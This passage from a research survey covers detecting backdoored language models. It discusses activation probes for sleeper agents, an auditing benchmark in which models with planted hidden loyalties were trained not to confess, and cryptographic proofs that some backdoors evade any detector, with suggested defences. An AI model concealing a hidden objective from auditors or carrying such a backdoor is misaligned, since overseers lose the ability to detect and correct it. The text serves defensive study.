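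A different kind of check would be more valuable. Where the publisher declares a base model, a hub could compare each flagged checkpoint with it, and where the developer has signed the original, checking the signature would settle most cases. The hub would then use the detector to choose which models to check this way. A "not flagged" result is also useful in this example, because it lowers the chance of an edit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

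### Reading the model's internal state

Another approach leaves the weights alone and looks at the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads a particular text. A probe is a simple formula that turns them into a score. To build one, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of sentences, average the activations for each, and take the difference. If the averages are $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$, a new text with activations $h$ scores

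$$(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)\cdot h.$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes could detect when models trained as sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.) Some of the probes used generic contrasts unrelated to the hidden trigger, so a defender could build them without knowing the trigger.

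Probes did less well in other tests. On a model poisoned during reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan found that generic probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. In the Jane Street puzzle, harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as the suspected triggers. The participants suspected that probes work only if training has given the model a recognizable internal state that accompanies bad behavior. If so, the excellent early results may depend on how researchers trained those sleeper agents.

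A defender who already knows the trigger can do much better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. The models' internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that responded to the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behavior, so a defender who disabled the wrong feature could leave the backdoor working.

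Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on the reverse problem, in which the defender knows which bad action to fear and wants to find what triggers it, such as a particular year. Their tools recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

Probes and WeightWatch both raise an alarm only when a trigger arrives, so they cannot certify a model in advance, but they could still stop an agent before it acts. False alarms are an even bigger problem in live traffic than on a model hub, because triggers may be extremely rare. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every request that contains the trigger.

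### Looking for a planted objective

All these methods look for a backdoor with a trigger. A model with a secret loyalty or another hidden disposition may have no trigger, so auditors instead investigate the model broadly to try to work out what is wrong with it. Researchers test how well this works by planting an objective in a model and asking others to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in one such exercise.

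*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behavior in four ways, which produced 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

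| Auditor's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Methods that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their hidden behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. These methods made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations.

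Some tools produced useful clues when the researchers tested them alone, but the auditor did not always reach the correct answer with them. It used the tools too little, could not separate the clues from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study appeared, might avoid some of these failures.

The setup also favored the auditor, which knew that every model had a hidden behavior. A real auditor has to consider that there may be none. *AuditBench* does not report how often the auditor would flag a model with no hidden behavior, and the base-rate problem would apply to those false positives too. The results suggest that an audit can find some secret loyalties, but that finding none is poor evidence that none exist.

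### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

There may be a limit to how much the detectors described so far can improve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can evade any practical detector if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier $\tilde h$ with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make tiny changes to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that reverse the decision. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$ that the bank could run,

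$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligibly small, where $h$ is an honestly trained classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company builds a check for a digital signature into the classifier:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}-h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

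The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers disagree. The backdoor can be added to any classifier and can survive further training. The proof does not cover someone who can read the weights, and that person might notice the signature check.

In the second setting, the bank has everything, including the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the program's starting random numbers. Detecting this would require solving a problem about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. This stronger proof covers one training method, random Fourier features, and a similar proof covers networks with a single hidden layer.

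The theorem shows that no efficient detector can work for every kind of model and every attacker, so a claim to detect backdoors has to specify which models and attackers it covers. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model, because the networks it applies to are far simpler. Language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all their weights.

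*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one large class of attacks cannot use this kind of hiding. Suppose an attacker plants a rule $V$, which decides whether an input is a trigger, purely by labeling training examples according to $V$. If the attack succeeds, the finished model reacts to inputs that $V$ classifies as triggers, so the training program has learned $V$ from the examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same program and learn $V$ too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

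Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when Kaneko based the rule on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result applies only when the defender has examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. Those might be available after an incident, but someone vetting an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko also stresses that the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness in training, and Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a rule in the weights in this way. An insider or someone who swaps the whole checkpoint may therefore be able to hide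 a backdoor better than an outsider who can only poison data.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defenses that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the training program correctly, though producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof helps only if the bank already knows which program it wants. The researchers left open the harder case, in which a company hired for its expertise also chooses the method. The bank could instead add random noise to every application before classifying it, which can stop tiny changes from activating the backdoor. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise would make the classifier useless for honest applications.
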